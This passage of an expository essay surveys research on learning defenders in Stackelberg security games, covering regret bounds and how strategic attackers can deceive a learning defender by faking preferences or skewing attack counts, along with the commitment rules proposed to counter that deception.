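The defender has infinitely many mixed strategies but only has to compare those at the corners of the regions. For types A and B, who switch targets at 1/4 and 3/4, these are the patrols that guard target 1 with probability 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. The loss changes linearly between adjacent corners, so the best patrol is always one of these four. The defender gives each patrol a weight, reduces that weight after every attack in proportion to the loss the patrol would have caused, and draws the next patrol with probability proportional to its weight.

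Regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, but the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ if the defender sees only which target was attacked. In the patrol example, the target often reveals the type, but in larger games the defender may need several test patrols to estimate how common each type is.

Several attackers may also respond to the same commitment at once. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this case when the defender knows every type's payoffs but not the fixed distribution of types. Ten attackers, each with two possible types and a choice of two targets, have 2²⁰ possible patterns of response, about a million. But if the defender controls only the single probability $p$, at most 20 switching points divide the range of $p$ into at most 21 regions, each with one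 pattern of response. This is why regret need not grow much with the number of attackers. If the defender sees the attackers' types, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ times a factor that depends mainly on the number of defender actions. The result assumes that no attacker's payoff depends on what the others do.

Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the defender knows the attacker types' payoffs. If the defender sees only the attacks, regret can reach the order of $2^{2L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits in a payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, that is $2^{64}$, more than any defender could sustain. In their proof, the only good commitments lie in a tiny region and the responses look the same everywhere else, so the defender learns nothing from a failed attempt about where to try next.

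If the defender also sees which type attacked, regret falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, even though the payoffs are still unknown. The defender estimates how common each type is, maps the regions of the common types, discards commitments that are clearly worse than the best, and repeats these steps with half the error tolerance. The MDP method of Bose and colleagues also needs a label giving each attacker's type.

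The defender can also learn a statistical model of the attacker's responses. *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes that similar commitments and similar attacker types lead to similar responses. Under this assumption, its algorithm has sublinear regret even if the responses are noisy and the types arrive in the worst possible order. The method suits poachers who shift gradually as patrols change, but not an attacker who jumps from one target to another.

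### An attacker who pretends the game is zero-sum

The searches above assume that the attacker responds sincerely. Letchford and colleagues explicitly rule out deception by supposing that the defender faces a new attacker in every round, or one who ignores the future. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), Gan, Guo and colleagues examine what happens when the same attacker stays and cares about later rounds.

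In the patrol example, the attacker's real gains are 2 and 6. Suppose it responds as if they were 10 and 4, the defender's own losses. It then attacks target 1 until the guard is there five-sevenths of the time, and the defender concludes that this is the switching point. The defender therefore adopts the maximin patrol, which is the best commitment against an attacker with those gains. The attacker attacks target 2 and really gains 6 × 5/7 = 4.29 instead of 1.5. The defender loses 2.86 instead of 1, although it could have limited its loss to 2.86 without observing any attacks.

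The attacker would gain less than 0.57 by pretending to care even more about target 1. If the switching point seemed to be above 5/7, the defender would prefer to steer the attacks to target 1, where the guard would stop most of them.

The attacker gives up surprisingly little by pretending. In a five-step search, it has to attack target 1 three times when it would prefer target 2, but its other two attacks come when target 2 has little protection. Its total gain during the search is 11.2, compared with 10.3 for an honest attacker in the search shown earlier. After the search, it no longer has to act against its own interests, because it really does prefer target 2 under the maximin patrol. Its behaviour always matches that of a genuine zero-sum attacker, so the defender cannot tell the two apart.

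Gan and colleagues prove that leading the defender to a maximin strategy is always an optimal deception in a security game. They leave out gains and losses during the search, and assume that the attacker keeps pretending afterwards. An attacker willing to stop pretending could do more damage, for example by ignoring target 1 until the guard has left it and then attacking it.

In other Stackelberg games, the attacker's best deception may produce a different outcome. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower does this by responding to every other commitment in a way that hurts the leader. As long as the follower stays consistent, deception can take away everything the leader hoped to gain from learning, but it can't push the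 leader's final payoff below maximin.

The attacker in these models needs to know the defender's payoffs to choose the best pretence. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, it can learn them by experiment if it can pose as many different attackers, as someone with many online accounts could. In the patrol example, it would try a different switching point under each identity and see whether the defender steers the attacks to target 2 or target 1. The defender's choice changes when the switching point is 5/7, which the attacker can find by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, just as the defender looked for 1/4.

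### Committing to a rule for using the evidence

An attacker can't mislead a defender who learns nothing. The earlier defender, who knew only that the attacker's gain from target 1 was between 1 and 3, loses 1.33 whatever the attacker pretends. Gan and colleagues look for a better approach than this fixed plan. Their defender commits in advance to a policy, which is a rule for responding to whatever the defender learns. The attacker knows the policy and decides which type to imitate.

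Suppose the defender's list contains type A and a zero-sum attacker. If the responses look like type A's, the defender guards target 1 a quarter of the time, as usual. If they look zero-sum, it guards target 1 slightly less than five-sevenths of the time. A real zero-sum attacker then hits target 1, and the defender loses 2.86, as it would have anyway. To pass as zero-sum, type A would also have to hit target 1, and would gain only 0.57. Type A gains more by responding honestly, so the defender's loss to it returns to 1.

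A longer list of possible attackers can force the defender to compromise. Suppose the list also includes an equal-values attacker, who gains 6 from either target. The best patrol against this attacker guards each target half the time, and type A could gain 3 by imitating this attacker. The defender could discourage the imitation by guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time, but would then lose 5 to the real equal-values attacker. The defender does better to use the half-and-half patrol against type A as well and lose 2 instead of 1.

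Gan and colleagues score a rule by its efficiency. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff by what it would have received if the attacker had been honest, and the efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. In the three-type example, with 10 added to every defender payoff, the efficiency is 0.89 with the compromise and 0.79 if the defender ignores deception. They don't score rules by worst-case payoff because no rule can beat maximin against a real zero-sum attacker, so that score couldn't separate good rules from bad ones. For a finite list of types, they can compute the most efficient rule in polynomial time, and it always makes honesty the attacker's best choice. In general Stackelberg games, the same problem is NP-hard.

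If the defender has no list, one proposed rule is to sometimes steer the attacker to a target other than the defender's favourite among those the attacker seems to find equally attractive. The better a target is for the defender, the more often the rule selects it. If the patrol defender learned a switching point of 5/7, it would steer half the attacks to each target, and type A's gain from pretending to be zero-sum would fall from 4.29 to 2.43. Type A would earn somewhat more from a milder pretence.

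In the main experiments, 10 guards protected 50 targets against 100 randomly generated attacker types. Ignoring deception did the defender very little harm when the attacker could imitate only those types, but a great deal when the researchers added the zero-sum type to every list. In the second case, the most efficient rule recovered much of the loss, and in some games nearly all of it. The rule that needs no list usually performed somewhere between that rule and ignoring deception. The second case is more relevant in practice, since a real attacker can imitate a zero-sum one. But the tests used only finite lists and assumed that the attacker knew the defender's rule.

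Learning can still help against an attacker who is both patient and strategic. The best-known result to the contrary comes from pricing, where a seller who faces the same patient buyer every day can't do better than charging one fixed price, because the buyer will hold back from buying to bring down future prices. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, show that pricing is unusual. In randomly generated Stackelberg games, the probability that a leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. Their leader has a prior over the types and commits at the start to a plan for all rounds. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but a simpler plan that learns only in the first few rounds did nearly as well in their simulations. They suggest that the prior is essential, because related work on worst-case objectives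 found that a fixed policy was optimal.

### Whether a defender who counts attacks can be misled

These methods assume that the attacker knows the defender's current commitment and best-responds to it, either sincerely or as part of a deception. An MDP defender makes neither assumption and needs only attack probabilities that stay the same while it plans.

The attacker doesn't have to see the guard's probabilities, but it does have to keep track of them and act on its forecasts. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* by Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), the follower never sees the leader's commitment and responds to its own forecasts, which must be calibrated. For example, over the nights when the attacker expects the guard to be at target 1 with probability 0.3, the guard's actual probability of being there must average about 0.3. The leader can then still learn to achieve the Stackelberg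 payoff in the long run, but cannot average more. In the patrol example, that payoff is a loss of 1 per night.

An MDP defender who estimates attack frequencies can also be misled, though the attacker doesn't do it by faking preferences. It only has to influence the counts. Take the earlier patrol defender who plans from the full record of attacks. An attacker who keeps the same tally can predict where the guard will be, and in the long run it gains 4.86 per night, more than it could get by deceiving the defender who learns from responses:

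| Defender | Attacker | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the switching point | Honest | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Learns the switching point | Pretends to be zero-sum | 2.86 | 4.29 |
| Maximin patrol | Hits its favourite target | 2.86 | 4.29 |
| MDP built on attack counts | Hits the unguarded target | 5.71 | 4.86 |

This attacker sacrifices nothing, because every attack that shifts the counts also succeeds. And the defender has no maximin floor, because it never randomises.

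A short memory makes the counts even easier to influence. In the web application, suppose the site runs Python with PostgreSQL and a database hacker has broken in every period. The defender's forecasts are all based on database hackers, and it has put the loss from an unknown attacker at 100. A database hacker then breaks in with unfamiliar tools, and the defender records an unknown attacker. Under the halving rule that Bose and colleagues use, the forecast loss from staying rises from 32.5 to 59 per period. The defender now expects a total discounted cost of 591 if it stays and 345 if it moves to PHP with PostgreSQL, so it moves. A single disguised attack has made the defender leave the only configuration where the unknown type never succeeds for the one where that type does the most damage, 87 per period.

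Players who learn from their own rewards have the same weakness. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower is the learner, and it favours options whose rewards could plausibly turn out to be high. The paper proves that, in a certain class of games, a leader can exploit this using only legal moves and earn more than it would in the SSE. The follower sees real rewards, but the leader chooses which ones. A defender who uses a bandit method is in a similar position when an attacker holds back to make a configuration look safe.

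How much a learner loses depends on how much deception the other side can afford. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure this in a game where a leader adjusts an incentive scheme to a follower with an unknown preference. The follower can distort its actions, but only up to a total budget $C_T$ over $T$ rounds. The best regret the leader can guarantee is of the order

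$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

A follower with no budget for deception behaves like an unknown environment, and regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does regret. Small distortions can even help the leader. In one example, the leader's estimates were biased, and the follower's attempt to mislead partly cancelled the bias. In this model, though, the follower loses something with every distortion. The attacker who hits the unguarded target loses nothing by misleading the defender, so a limited budget would not protect a defender who plans from attack counts.
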